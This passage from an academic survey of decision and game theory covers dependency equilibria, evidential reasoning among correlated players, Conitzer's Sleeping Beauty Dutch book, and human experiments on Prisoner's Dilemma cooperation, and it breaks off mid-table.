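Allowing the players' choices to be correlated makes cooperation an equilibrium, but it also makes many worse outcomes equilibria. In the Hi-Lo game, suppose that the players always make opposite choices and each is equally likely to choose High. Whichever option a player chooses, they expect the other player to choose the opposite, so they expect to get nothing. Neither option is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It is also a dependency equilibrium for one player to be certain to choose High and the other Low.

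Hi-Lo has another family of mixed equilibria. For both acts to have the same expected payoff V, the chance of a match must be V after choosing Low and V/2 after choosing High. For example, when V is 0.8, the probability that both players choose High is 0.1, the probability that both choose Low is 0.6, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.15. V can be anything between 0 and 1. When it is 2/3, the choices are independent, which gives the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. In all of these equilibria, each player expects less than they would get if both were certain to choose Low, and less than half of what they would get if both chose High.

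In matching pennies, any probability of a match from 0 to 1 can belong to a dependency equilibrium, provided each player is equally likely to show heads or tails. At either extreme, one player is certain to lose. In standard theory, that player can secure an even chance by tossing the coin, but in this equilibrium they believe the other player's coin will land against them however their own lands. A player whose coin is truly private has good reason to reject that belief.

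Spohn and his co-authors mention two further rules that could exclude bad equilibria, but adopt neither. Under the first, players look for an equilibrium in which the act they take is strictly better than the alternative. This excludes the always-opposite equilibria of Hi-Lo. Under the second, players choose an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. This selects High in Hi-Lo and would make cooperation rationally required in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

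But it is hard to see how a player could follow a rule for choosing equilibria. A player chooses an act, whereas an equilibrium also includes beliefs about what the other player will do given each act. Someone who believes that the co-player always does the opposite cannot bring about a match just by preferring it. The rule would have to specify what players should believe, but EDT only specifies what they should do given their beliefs.

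Several dependency equilibria often remain even after ruling out outcomes that could be improved for everyone. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of some money, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the small version that Spohn and his co-authors analyse, the proposer can keep $3 of $4 or split the money equally. Both divisions, if accepted, are dependency equilibria. The equal split is one because the proposer may expect the responder to reject the unequal offer. With more possible divisions, every one of them would be an equilibrium. Both players choose at once in this version, but in the usual game the responder sees the offer first, which raises a difficulty. Rejecting a low offer then tells the responder nothing more about the proposer, so an evidential responder who cares only about money accepts it. A proposer who knows this has no reason to expect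 a rejection. Spohn and his co-authors have not yet extended their definition to games in which players move in turn.

### Mutual knowledge and deliberation

Game theorists often justify Nash equilibrium by asking what players would do if they knew enough about one another. Spohn and his co-authors give a parallel argument for dependency equilibrium. Suppose that the players share a joint distribution, including the probabilities conditional on acts they will not take, and that each knows that the others hold it and choose acts with the highest conditional expected utility. Then no act with a lower conditional expected utility than another available to the same player can have positive probability, so the distribution is a dependency equilibrium. They admit that the theorem is "as trivial as in the case" of Nash equilibrium. Someone could create this shared knowledge by publicly recommending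 a distribution, but the players would have a reason to reject any distribution that was not an equilibrium.

The argument doesn't explain how players who cannot communicate would come to share a distribution. Ann and Bob, whose priors gave them correlations of 2/3 and 1/3, each followed EDT, but they were not in any equilibrium together. The argument also doesn't explain why a player in a mixed equilibrium cooperates with probability x, since both acts are equally good. Spohn avoids part of this problem by interpreting these probabilities as other people's beliefs about the player, but those people still need some reason for their beliefs.

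Dependency equilibria can also be justified as the points where deliberation would end. Spohn and his co-authors adapt Skyrms's approach, in which players gradually raise the probabilities of acts that currently look better. Each player starts with beliefs about everyone's choices and revises them step by step, assuming that the others reason from the same beliefs. They study one rule that favours acts with above-average conditional expected utility and another that favours only the best acts. Under either rule, the process may never settle, but if it does, it settles at a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and his co-authors warn that both rules may gradually destroy the correlation between the players' choices, because they adjust each player's probabilities separately.

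They therefore propose a rule that raises the probability of whole *combinations* in which every player's act is best. They compare it to recording how often each combination has occurred, rather than each player's choices separately. Suppose two players start with x at 0.5 and ρ at 0.6, so that each matched outcome has probability 0.4 and each mismatch 0.1. Cooperating is better for both, so probability moves to mutual cooperation from the other three outcomes, whose probabilities shrink in proportion. P(C2|D1) stays at 0.2, because the two outcomes in which player 1 defects shrink at the same rate. P(C2|C1) rises towards 1, and the players end up certain to cooperate.

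But this rule can strengthen a correlation as well as preserve it. If ρ starts at 0.4, each matched outcome has probability 0.35 and each mismatch 0.15. Defecting is worth 1.6 and cooperating 1.4, so probability moves to mutual defection. One player's defection then becomes stronger evidence that the other will defect, which lowers the value of defecting. When that value reaches 1.4, each player cooperates with probability 0.4, the correlation has risen to 1/2, and gradual revision stops at one of the mixed equilibria in Spohn's table. The players began with an evidential reason to defect and lost it without learning anything new about each other. I doubt that this kind of reasoning could justify the stronger correlation, though a record of past games might.

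### The geometry of dependency equilibria

The conditions for a mixed dependency equilibrium are polynomial equations in the joint probabilities, so mathematicians can study the solutions geometrically. In *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) named the set of solutions the Spohn variety. Its Nash equilibria are the points where the players' choices are independent.

With two players and two acts each, there are three free probabilities and two equations, so the equilibria normally form a curve. For most payoffs this is an elliptic curve, which is smooth, but for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs it splits into two pieces, one for each factor of (w − v)(z − y) = 0. The pieces cross at the equilibrium where each player is equally likely to do either act and the chance of a match is 3/4.

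Larger games have many more equilibria. A game with three players and two acts each has seven free probabilities but only three equations, so the mixed equilibria, if there are any, typically form a four-dimensional set. *Game theory of undirected graphical models* (2024) notes that the set is either empty or as large as the equations allow. The same games typically have only finitely many Nash equilibria.

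The equations do not determine what happens when some acts have probability zero. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry*, first replace Spohn's inequality with an equation, so that all acts must be equally good in the limit. This excludes some ordinary Nash equilibria. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, for example, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Meeting at the first player's favourite is a Nash equilibrium that gives that player 2. Choosing the other concert can never be worth more than 1 to them, so no sequence of probabilities makes the two acts equally good in the limit.

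To bring the Nash equilibria back for most games, Portakal and Windisch also allow sequences of numbers that are not probabilities, including negative and complex ones. Unlike Spohn's definition, theirs counts lone defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as an equilibrium, although the lone cooperator could have guaranteed a better payoff by defecting. The wider definition is convenient for algebra, but an equilibrium that depends on negative probabilities does not describe beliefs that anyone could hold.

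Kidambi and colleagues return to Spohn's inequality and prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two acts each is a dependency equilibrium, a claim Spohn had stated without a formal proof. They also prove that every Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many dependency equilibria that both players prefer to mutual defection.

Other recent work reduces the number of equilibria by limiting which players' choices can be evidence about each other. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) represents the players as points in a graph, with lines between those whose choices may depend directly on each other. If Ann and Bob are connected but Carol is not, Ann's choice can be evidence about Bob's but not about Carol's. If no players are connected, the mixed equilibria are Nash equilibria. If every pair is connected, they are all the mixed dependency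 equilibria. A two-player game has only one possible line, so the method cannot narrow down the equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) provides software that computes the equations for a given game but does not determine which solution players should expect.

### Players who are unsure of one another's types

So far, each player has known the other's payoffs. Treutlein extends dependency equilibrium to Bayesian games, in which each player has a type that determines their values and options. Each player knows only their own type. The joint distribution now gives the probability of each combination of acts under each combination of types. A player evaluates an act by conditioning on the act and their own type, again using limits for acts with probability zero.

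In Treutlein's example, there are two equally likely types, and Treutlein assumes that players of the same type always act alike. A player who cooperates gives 2 to everyone, themselves included. A player who acts selfishly gives 3 to everyone of their own type and nothing to the other type. The best case for cooperation is that the two types are certain to make matching choices. Even then, with one other player, cooperating is worth 4 (2 from themselves and 2 from the other player), while acting selfishly is worth 4.5 (3 from themselves and a 1/2 chance of 3 from a player of the same type). So no dependency equilibrium gives cooperation any probability.

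Cooperation becomes possible in a larger group. Each additional player adds 2 to a cooperator's payoff and 1.5 to a selfish player's, while cooperating reduces what a player gives themselves by only 1, regardless of group size. With more than two other players, cooperating gives the higher payoff if the types' choices are certain to match. With ten others, cooperating yields 22 and acting selfishly yields 18, and universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

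Uncertainty about how the others reason weakens the case for cooperating. Treutlein considers players who think that some of the others do not reason evidentially and that those players' choices are independent of their own. Such a player weights the gains from cooperating by the chance that another player also reasons evidentially. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a co-player who reasons evidentially is certain to make the same choice as the player, and any other co-player chooses independently. The player then needs at least a 1/2 chance of facing an evidential reasoner to justify cooperating.

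The theorem about better outcomes also holds when players' types are unknown. A plan that assigns one act to each type of player is a dependency equilibrium if every player, whatever their type, expects to do at least as well under it as under some Bayesian Nash equilibrium. But if the players' choices are independent at every step of the limiting sequence, the only dependency equilibria are Bayesian Nash equilibria. So even with unknown types, one still needs a reason to expect the choices to be dependent.

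Treutlein suggests that players who cannot communicate might choose among the equilibria by all settling on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a compromise. If the alternative to compromise is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, this solution is a dependency equilibrium. But the players never bargain, so it is unclear what would happen if they failed to agree. Treutlein leaves this question open, although different answers can lead to different compromises.

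## Other ways to model correlated players

Dependency equilibrium starts from a joint distribution that the players share. Other models of correlated players start from how each player predicts the others, from a player's fear that others will detect what it intends to do, or from a norm about how to choose. Several also recommend cooperating in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, but a single joint distribution cannot always represent their assumptions.

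### Forecasts that depend on one's own strategy

In *Evidential Equilibria*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2015) give each player a projection function, which maps each strategy the player might adopt to a forecast of the other players' strategies. A strategy here is a probability of cooperating, θ. With the identity function, a player who would cooperate with probability 0.3 expects the co-player to cooperate with probability 0.3 too. With a constant function, the forecast is the same whatever strategy the player adopts, which al-Nowaihi and Dhami call causal reasoning.

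The projection functions stay fixed, and each player picks the strategy that does best against the forecast that goes with it. The result is an evidential equilibrium, even if the forecasts are wrong. It is a *consistent* evidential equilibrium if the forecast that goes with each player's chosen strategy is correct.

With the standard payoffs, a player with the identity function expects 1 + θ, as in the earlier example of a shared policy, and therefore cooperates. Two such players are in a consistent evidential equilibrium. If one player has the identity function and the other is sure that their co-player will cooperate regardless, the first cooperates and the second defects. This is an evidential equilibrium but not a consistent one, because the cooperator expected the other player to cooperate. Two players with constant functions both defect, and their equilibrium is consistent only if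 each expected the other to defect. Consistency requires only that each player's forecast for the chosen strategy be correct, so two players who both cooperate never find out whether their forecasts for defection were right.

A projection function gives a separate joint distribution over the two players' acts for each strategy θ. Once a player has adopted some θ, the two acts are independent, so a player with the identity function and a θ of 1/2 assigns probability 1/4 to both cooperating. Combining these distributions into one requires probabilities for the strategies, as in the model where players share an unknown chance of cooperating. If the only strategies are certain cooperation and certain defection, the identity function amounts to perfect mirroring, which is compatible with any act credence.

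Spohn and his co-authors say that for two players, consistent evidential equilibria are the same as dependency equilibria, except for the technical difference that projection functions start from mixed strategies. That difference matters in the earlier example with a temptation payoff of 6, where players with the identity function each cooperate with probability 2/3 and correctly forecast the other's probability. Their acts are independent, so defecting has a conditional expected utility of about 4.33 and cooperating only 1.33. A dependency equilibrium can't give cooperation a positive probability when its conditional expected utility is lower than that of defecting.

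A further problem arises with three players, because a projection function makes a separate forecast for each of the others and so treats them as independent of one another. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol share a joint distribution that gives every combination of acts a positive probability. Ann thinks that, given her own act, Bob's act is no evidence about Carol's, and Bob thinks the same of Ann's act, given his own. Carol's chance of cooperating must then be the same for every combination of Ann's and Bob's acts, so neither act is evidence about hers. Spohn and his co-authors conclude that three or more players cannot have common knowledge of their projection functions unless the functions are constant. Perfect mirroring seems to be an exception, because Ann's act then settles both of the others' acts, so neither of those gives her further evidence about the other.

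The model's predictions depend heavily on the choice of function. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of a cake and get nothing if the claims exceed the whole. A player who expects the other to claim a ninth of whatever they claim themselves will claim nine tenths of the cake. With suitable functions, any division in which both get something is a consistent evidential equilibrium, so the theory rules out very little in this game without independent evidence about how people form their forecasts.

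### Is projection a mistake?

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard projection as a useful heuristic but not as valid reasoning. They illustrate this with the Calvinist doctrine that God has already decided whom to save, so good works cannot earn salvation but may be a sign of it. Suppose that being saved is worth 3 without good works and 2 with them, and that not being saved is worth 1 without them and 0 with them. A person who does good works with probability q, and takes q as the probability of being saved, expects a payoff of 1 + q. This is highest when q = 1, so the person does good works. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami object that avoiding good works is best whether or not the person is saved, so by classical logic it is best.

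This is the dominance argument again, and an evidentialist can resist it because its premises are about what would be best for someone who knew whether they were saved, while its conclusion is about someone who does not know. The student who argued herself out of studying for an exam could have used the same reasoning.

In an earlier working paper, *Evidential equilibria* (2013), Dhami and al-Nowaihi also accuse people who project of having inconsistent beliefs. Their example is the "Repent!" experiment, in which they report that the two groups estimated that 63.5 and 76.7 per cent of students would choose as they did. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, but they are consistent because, like the two matching probabilities, they are conditional on different acts. A single student could hold both as conditional probabilities and treat everyone alike, provided they thought each person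 had about a 0.39 chance of agreeing. The correlation would then be about 0.4, which is too low for EDT to favour cooperation under the standard payoffs.

### Magical thinking as a fixed trait

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, give each person a fixed degree of magical thinking, m, which applies in every game. The person thinks that with probability m the co-player will make the same choice as them, and that otherwise the co-player will cooperate with probability q, the overall rate of cooperation. This is the fixed-correlation model with m in place of ρ, so with the standard payoffs a person cooperates if m exceeds 1/2. In equilibrium, q must equal the proportion of people whose m is high enough for them to cooperate. If m is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, half of people cooperate. With the prison terms used earlier, where staying silent loses more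 against a confessor than against someone who stays silent, the cutoff is about 0.28, so 72 per cent stay silent.

These players misjudge how likely their co-players are to cooperate. A person whose m is 0.8 cooperates and expects their co-player to cooperate with probability 0.9. But Daley and Sadowski assume that people's degrees of magical thinking are independent, so half of this person's co-players defect. In the even population, cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2.

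Nor can two people with different degrees share a joint distribution. If their degrees are m₁ and m₂, the law of total probability requires that

P(C2) − q = m₁[P(C1) − q]

P(C1) − q = m₂[P(C2) − q].

Unless both degrees are 1, this is possible only if P(C1) and P(C2) both equal q. The two choices then have a single correlation, which would have to equal both m₁ and m₂. If q is 0 or 1, neither choice varies and the correlation is undefined. Two people with the same degree can share the distribution of the fixed-correlation model.

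Daley and Sadowski's main result is a representation theorem, which connects the model to observable choices, namely the acts that each person prefers across many Prisoner's Dilemmas. They state five conditions on these choices. One is that larger gains from defecting never turn a defector into a cooperator. Another is that people who defect more readily must also be more sensitive to the gain from exploiting a cooperator. They prove that the model can explain the choices if and only if the choices meet all five conditions, and that the choices then determine each person's m.

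For example, suppose that mutual cooperation is always worth 1 more than mutual defection. A person is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when defecting gains 1 whether the co-player cooperates or defects, as in the standard table. The same person is also indifferent when defecting gains 1/2 against a cooperator and 3/2 against a defector. Both can be true only if m is 1/2 and the person expects half of independent co-players to defect.

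Choices alone cannot show what kind of dependence a person has in mind. Daley and Sadowski define magical thinking as the belief that one's act *influences* the co-player, but they acknowledge that an evidential decision theorist would make the same choices in these games. They say their approach presupposes that magical thinking is an error, so the theorem is not evidence that it is. Spohn and his co-authors object that the definition attributes a causal belief to people who may hold only a probabilistic one.

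### Players who may give themselves away

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) models players who believe that if they changed their strategy, others might change theirs too, for example because a blush revealed the intention to defect. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and expects cooperation, but thinks that if they switched to defecting, the co-player would notice with probability d and defect as well. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2d, which is less than the 2 they expect from cooperating if d exceeds 1/2.

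The model specifies each player's counterfactual beliefs, which are beliefs about what the others would do if the player switched strategies. Halpern and Pass assume that everyone is rational, that everyone believes the others would stay rational even after such a switch, and so on. They prove that these assumptions exclude only the strategies removed by repeatedly eliminating any strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1, so cooperating survives. Defecting can yield 3, so it survives too, and the theory allows either act.

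Halpern and Pass later defined a translucent equilibrium, which rules out some outcomes. As Spohn and his co-authors describe it, each player must get at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition, but lone defection does not, because the cooperator gets 0 and could have guaranteed 1 by defecting.

Counterfactual beliefs are not conditional probabilities and need not agree with any joint distribution that also describes the player's actual beliefs. The longer version of *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) allows them to differ completely from the actual beliefs. When both players are certain to cooperate, however, a joint distribution does not determine P(C2|D1), so it is compatible with whatever they believe about switching. The longer version also considers limiting how much switching can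 change a player's beliefs about the others to at most ε. If ε is zero, the result is the usual theory, in which both players defect. With the standard payoffs, cooperating can be worthwhile only if ε is at least 1/2.

If the co-player could see the blush, the player's intention would affect the co-player's choice, and a causal decision theorist could cooperate for that reason. Translucency therefore explains cooperation between people who face each other better than it explains cooperation between twins in separate rooms. The same is true of Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read one another before acting, as Howard's MIRROR does.

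### Choosing one strategy for everyone

The economist John Roemer changes the question a player asks and leaves the player's beliefs unspecified. A Nash player asks "given what others are playing, what is the best strategy for me?" (Roemer 2018), while a Kantian player asks which single strategy they would most like everyone to play. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the Kantian player cooperates, since mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. *Kantian equilibrium* is also known as Hofstadter equilibrium, and *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) traces its mathematical definition to three separate lines of research. Roemer attributes this way of choosing to solidarity rather than altruism, meaning that people cooperate because it best serves their own goals.

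In Roemer's theory of Kantian equilibrium, players compare only outcomes in which all act alike, so the theory does not require conditional probabilities. If the comparison is read as a forecast, each player expects the others to mirror her choice perfectly, and a single joint distribution can represent this expectation. Spohn and his co-authors point out that, on this reading, Kantian equilibria are special cases of dependency equilibria, because players who expect every deviation to be matched have no reason to deviate. Roemer's players, however, follow a norm and need not expect others to match their deviations.

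Players in different positions can universalise a *change* in their actions. In *evolutionary stability of kantian optimization*, fishers share a lake where each hour of fishing yields less as the total rises. A fisher may increase their hours by some factor only if they would be happy for all the others to do the same. The fishers are in a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium when nobody would like everyone's hours to change by the same factor.

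Suppose, for example, that two fishers who do not mind the work each catch 12 fish an hour, minus one for every hour the two fish in total. If each treats the other's hours as fixed, both fish for 4 hours and catch 16. If both fish for 3 hours, each catches 18, and neither would want both to fish more or less. If one could change their hours while the other stayed at 3, they would fish for 4.5 hours and catch about 20. Hours of 4 and 2 are also a Kantian equilibrium, with catches of 24 and 12, so here the rule determines the total hours but not how the fishers divide them.

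Roemer notes that the simple version of the equilibrium also exists in some asymmetric games. But making the same choice is not always best, as Fourny's example showed. Grillo (2026) proposes another way of universalising choices. Unlike the alternatives, it guarantees that everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium.

### The same player at another moment

A forgetful player can face a correlation problem alone. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) studies games in which players forget what they knew or did. An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. In an *EDT equilibrium*, no player gains by changing what they do at an information set, assuming the change occurs at every point in it. The player's behaviour at other information sets and the other players' strategies stay fixed. In a CDT equilibrium, the player considers a change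 at the present point only.

An absentminded driver illustrates the difference. The driver comes to three identical exits in a row and cannot remember how many have gone by. Only the third leads home, which is worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. Suppose the driver plans to take the first exit. On the causal assumption, driving on once means leaving at the second exit, which is also worth 0, so the plan is a CDT equilibrium. On the evidential assumption, a driver who continues with probability c at one exit does so at every exit, so the expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c). This reaches a maximum of about 0.89 when c is 2/3, so the original plan is not an EDT equilibrium.

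Every Nash equilibrium in these games is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. A CDT equilibrium always exists, but an EDT equilibrium may not exist when there are several players. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a penalty taker who can score only if she picks the same side at two moments she cannot tell apart. If she is predictable, the goalkeeper blocks the shot, and if she randomises, she may pick different sides and miss, so for some payoffs no pair of strategies is an EDT equilibrium.

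Both players defect in an EDT equilibrium of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, despite the concept's name. The players are separate, so when one deviates, the other's strategy stays the same, even if they are twins. A modeller could represent the twins as one forgetful player who takes both turns, but this also changes the payoffs. If that player receives the total, cooperating on one turn adds 1 to it whatever happens on the other, so CDT also recommends cooperating. As with projection functions, no single joint distribution covers all the strategies the player compares.

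### Conitzer's Dutch book

The evidential assumption becomes more contentious when a person can tell two situations apart but has no reason to act differently in them. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) uses a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

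In the original problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails they wake her again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each waking, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she accepts every bet, she loses 5 however the coin lands. But a halfer who follows EDT declines the bet offered at each waking, because she reasons that after tails she would buy it twice. Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are safe from Dutch books, on the implicit assumption that every waking gives Beauty the same information.

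Conitzer drops that assumption. Beauty now wakes in a coloured room on both days. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If Beauty wakes in a white room, three possibilities remain for Monday and Tuesday: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3, so the second coin came up "opposite" with probability 2/3.

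The bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday, which costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin comes up grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the coin came up opposite. If she always accepts, her gains are as follows.

| | Grey (probability 1/2) | Opposite (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in the first white or black room | −24 | +9 |
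| Bet in the second such room | Not offered | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet has an expected gain of 1, so Beauty accepts it under either theory. In a white room, a causal decision theorist values the other bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines. An evidential decision theorist takes accepting as a sign that she also accepts in a black room, since nothing but the colour distinguishes the two. She therefore counts a gain of 18 if the coin came up opposite:

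2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

She accepts, does the same in a black room, and is sure to lose 2.

Before the experiment, a policy of accepting the bet in coloured rooms has an expected value of −3. The policy looks better from inside a white room because Beauty has ruled out black then grey, the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money, but still counts the black rooms in which accepting wins.

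### What an evidentialist can reject

The argument relies on a correlation between decisions that Beauty makes with *different* information. Let g be the amount by which accepting in a white room, compared with declining, raises the probability that she accepts in a black one. Accepting then has the higher expected utility by

2/3 × (9 + 9g) − 1/3 × 24 = 6g − 2,

so the Dutch book works only if g exceeds 1/3. An EDT equilibrium holds behaviour at other information sets fixed, which makes g zero, and Beauty declines.

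Conitzer thinks denying the correlation is unreasonable. Someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left should expect her to be kind to people on her right too. He adds that Beauty might learn from a brain examination that the colour of a room does not influence her decision, and one such case is enough for a Dutch book. This seems right if Beauty does not yet know what she will do, but an evidentialist has a better reply if she does. If she is certain that she declines in coloured rooms, and thinks that accepting now would be an isolated lapse, g is zero and she has no reason to change her mind. But this reply is the tickle defence, and the same self-knowledge would remove her evidential reason to cooperate with a twin.

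She could instead reject the probabilities. If she treats her current waking as a random one from only those in white or black rooms, the probability of "opposite" is only 1/2. Accepting is then worth −3, as it was before the experiment. Conitzer replies that it is hard to justify leaving out the grey wakings without appealing to the bets, and that beliefs should not depend on which bets are on offer.

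Beauty could also choose a policy before learning the colour of the room. She would then decline the later bet, but she would no longer be evaluating each act by her evidence at the time. If she cannot keep to a policy, foreseeing this bet does not help much, because refusing Sunday's bet would only make things worse on average. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 3 on Sunday for someone to stop her betting later.

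Finally, an evidentialist can deny that a sure loss shows irrationality. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends causal decision theorists this way in a similar game, arguing that each did the best they could given what the other was doing. Conitzer's case is harder to dismiss than many because the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty does and could tell her his whole plan in advance. But causal decision theorists face the same difficulty. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against the thirders whom Briggs's proof had seemed to protect, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe another that does not involve Sleeping Beauty. More recently, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's problem.

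Conitzer also replaces the forgetful Beauty with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account. Both wake with probability 1/2, and otherwise only one wakes, with White and Black equally likely. A twin who wakes believes with probability 2/3 that the other is awake, and assumes that the other bets as she does. The calculation is the same as before, and together they are certain to lose 2. Conitzer is more cautious here, since the Prisoner's Dilemma already shows that rational people can do badly as a group. But unlike the prisoners, the twins want exactly the same thing.

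The loss does not occur in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Both prisoners are certain to play, so neither learns anything that makes a shared policy look better than it did at the start, and mutual cooperation remains the best shared policy. The Dutch book is therefore an objection to EDT as a general theory but does not directly support defecting against a twin. Conitzer suggests that evidentialists might limit their theory to evidence about the environment, such as a predictor's past forecast, and exclude evidence about similar decisions. That would keep the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem but give up cooperation with a twin. If Lewis was right that the two problems are the same, it is hard to see where one kind of evidence ends and the other begins.

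## What experiments with people and language models show

Experiments can show whether people treat their own choices as evidence about a co-player, but not whether they should. Cooperation rates alone cannot show whether people reason this way. *Evidential Equilibria* reports cooperation rates of about 50 per cent in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and 60 per cent when experimenters use a friendly label such as "cooperative game". In one study, 37 per cent of students and 56 per cent of prison inmates cooperated.

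Al-Nowaihi and Dhami think the only satisfactory explanation for cooperation is that many players expect others to mirror their choices. But people may also cooperate because they think it is fair, care about the other player or make a mistake. To tell these reasons apart, experimenters need to know what players expect and whether those expectations affect their choices.

### What players expect of each other

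According to *Evidential Equilibria*, cooperators and defectors both put the probability that others will make the same choice as them at between 0.6 and 0.7, which is close to the 2/3 that a uniform prior gives in the shared-chance model.

Whether such estimates justify cooperating under EDT depends on the payoffs. If the chance of a match is 0.65 after either act, cooperating has an expected value of 1.3 with the standard payoffs and defecting 1.7. But in one dilemma that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky used, two cooperators got 75 each, two defectors got 30 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got 85 while the cooperator got 25. With these payoffs, EDT favors cooperating if the chance of a match is the same after either act and above about 0.57. At 0.65, cooperating has an expected value of 57.5 and defecting 49.25.

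However, these calculations need both conditional probabilities from the same person, and the estimates come from different people. Suppose that no player's expectation depends on their own choice, but those who expect 65 per cent of others to cooperate do so themselves, and those who expect 35 per cent defect. The two groups would give the same estimates as before, even though nobody treated their own act as evidence.

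Differences in how strongly people project their own attitudes onto others are more informative. In Krueger and Acevedo's *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2007), players who projected were more likely to cooperate. EDT predicts this, because cooperating is more attractive to a player who expects a stronger correlation between the two choices. But the result could also arise because trusting people tend both to see others as similar to themselves and to cooperate.

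In *Evidential reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2005), Acevedo and Krueger compared human and non-human partners. *Evidential Equilibria* takes their results to show that people reason evidentially about humans but not about non-humans. This makes sense if people think other humans are more like them. A difference in cooperation alone would be weaker evidence of evidential reasoning, since people may care more about what a human wins.

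In three studies published in 2012, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone used a modified dilemma. As Busemeyer and Pothos describe them, participants advised an imaginary player whether to cooperate, and judged how rational and how moral that player was. Social projection fitted all three kinds of answer better than the rival theories did. An advantage of this design is that participants had no choice of their own to justify. But people may recommend a line of reasoning to someone else without using it themselves.

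### Whether the forecast comes before the choice

People might choose for reasons other than what they expect others to do, and only then conclude that others will do the same. For example, a defector may feel less guilty if they believe that the co-player is defecting too. Forecasts and choices would then be correlated even though the forecasts had no effect on the choices.

People may also forecast the other player's choice first and then respond to the forecast, without treating their own act as evidence. The volunteer's dilemma helps to test this, because volunteering is worthwhile only if the other player abstains. People who respond to a forecast should therefore volunteer when they expect the other player to abstain, whereas projection predicts that volunteers will expect others to volunteer. In studies with more than 1,000 participants, Krueger and colleagues found that people tended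 to expect others to decide as they did. This counts against the forecast-first explanation, but people who choose first and forecast afterwards would produce the same pattern.

Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, describe experiments in which participants rated their own traits and a partner's. Those who rated themselves before learning whether they would cooperate or compete with the partner projected their traits onto the partner only if they were going to cooperate. Those who rated themselves afterwards projected in both cases, though much less if they were going to compete. Toma and Woltin compare these two arrangements to the situations before and after a choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison is loose, because the participants were describing personalities, not predicting a co-player's choice.

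Related experiments suggest that projection partly serves people's self-image. Participants projected their traits onto a partner when joint success was likely, but not when it was unlikely. In another study where success was likely, participants projected only if they learned that their own traits would be responsible for it. If hopes of success also affect forecasts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the wish to cooperate may lead players to expect a matching choice, rather than the expectation making them want to cooperate.

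None of these designs fully separates evidential reasoning from choosing first and forecasting afterwards. In a better test, experimenters would ask each player for both conditional probabilities before the player had any reason to favour one act, then change those probabilities to see whether the player's choice changed too. Experimenters could also tell some players what the co-player has done, so that those players' own acts can no longer be evidence about it.

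### Cooperation when the co-player's choice is unknown

In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), participants played several one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters told them the co-player's choice in some games but not in others. When participants knew that the co-player had defected, 3 per cent cooperated. When they knew that the co-player had cooperated, 16 per cent did, and when they did not know the co-player's choice, 37 per cent did.

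Learning the co-player's choice makes people less likely to cooperate, even if the co-player has cooperated. This appears to break the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would prefer an act whether or not a fact is true should also prefer it when they don't know if the fact is true. But EDT predicts this pattern for players who expect a strong enough correlation. Merely adjusting forecasts to fit a choice would not explain it.

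Later experiments found smaller effects. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) compares the original study with replications by Croson (1999) and Li and Taplin (2002), and with its own experiment. The table gives the percentage of players who defected.

| Study | Co-player known to defect | Co-player known to cooperate | Co-player's choice unknown |
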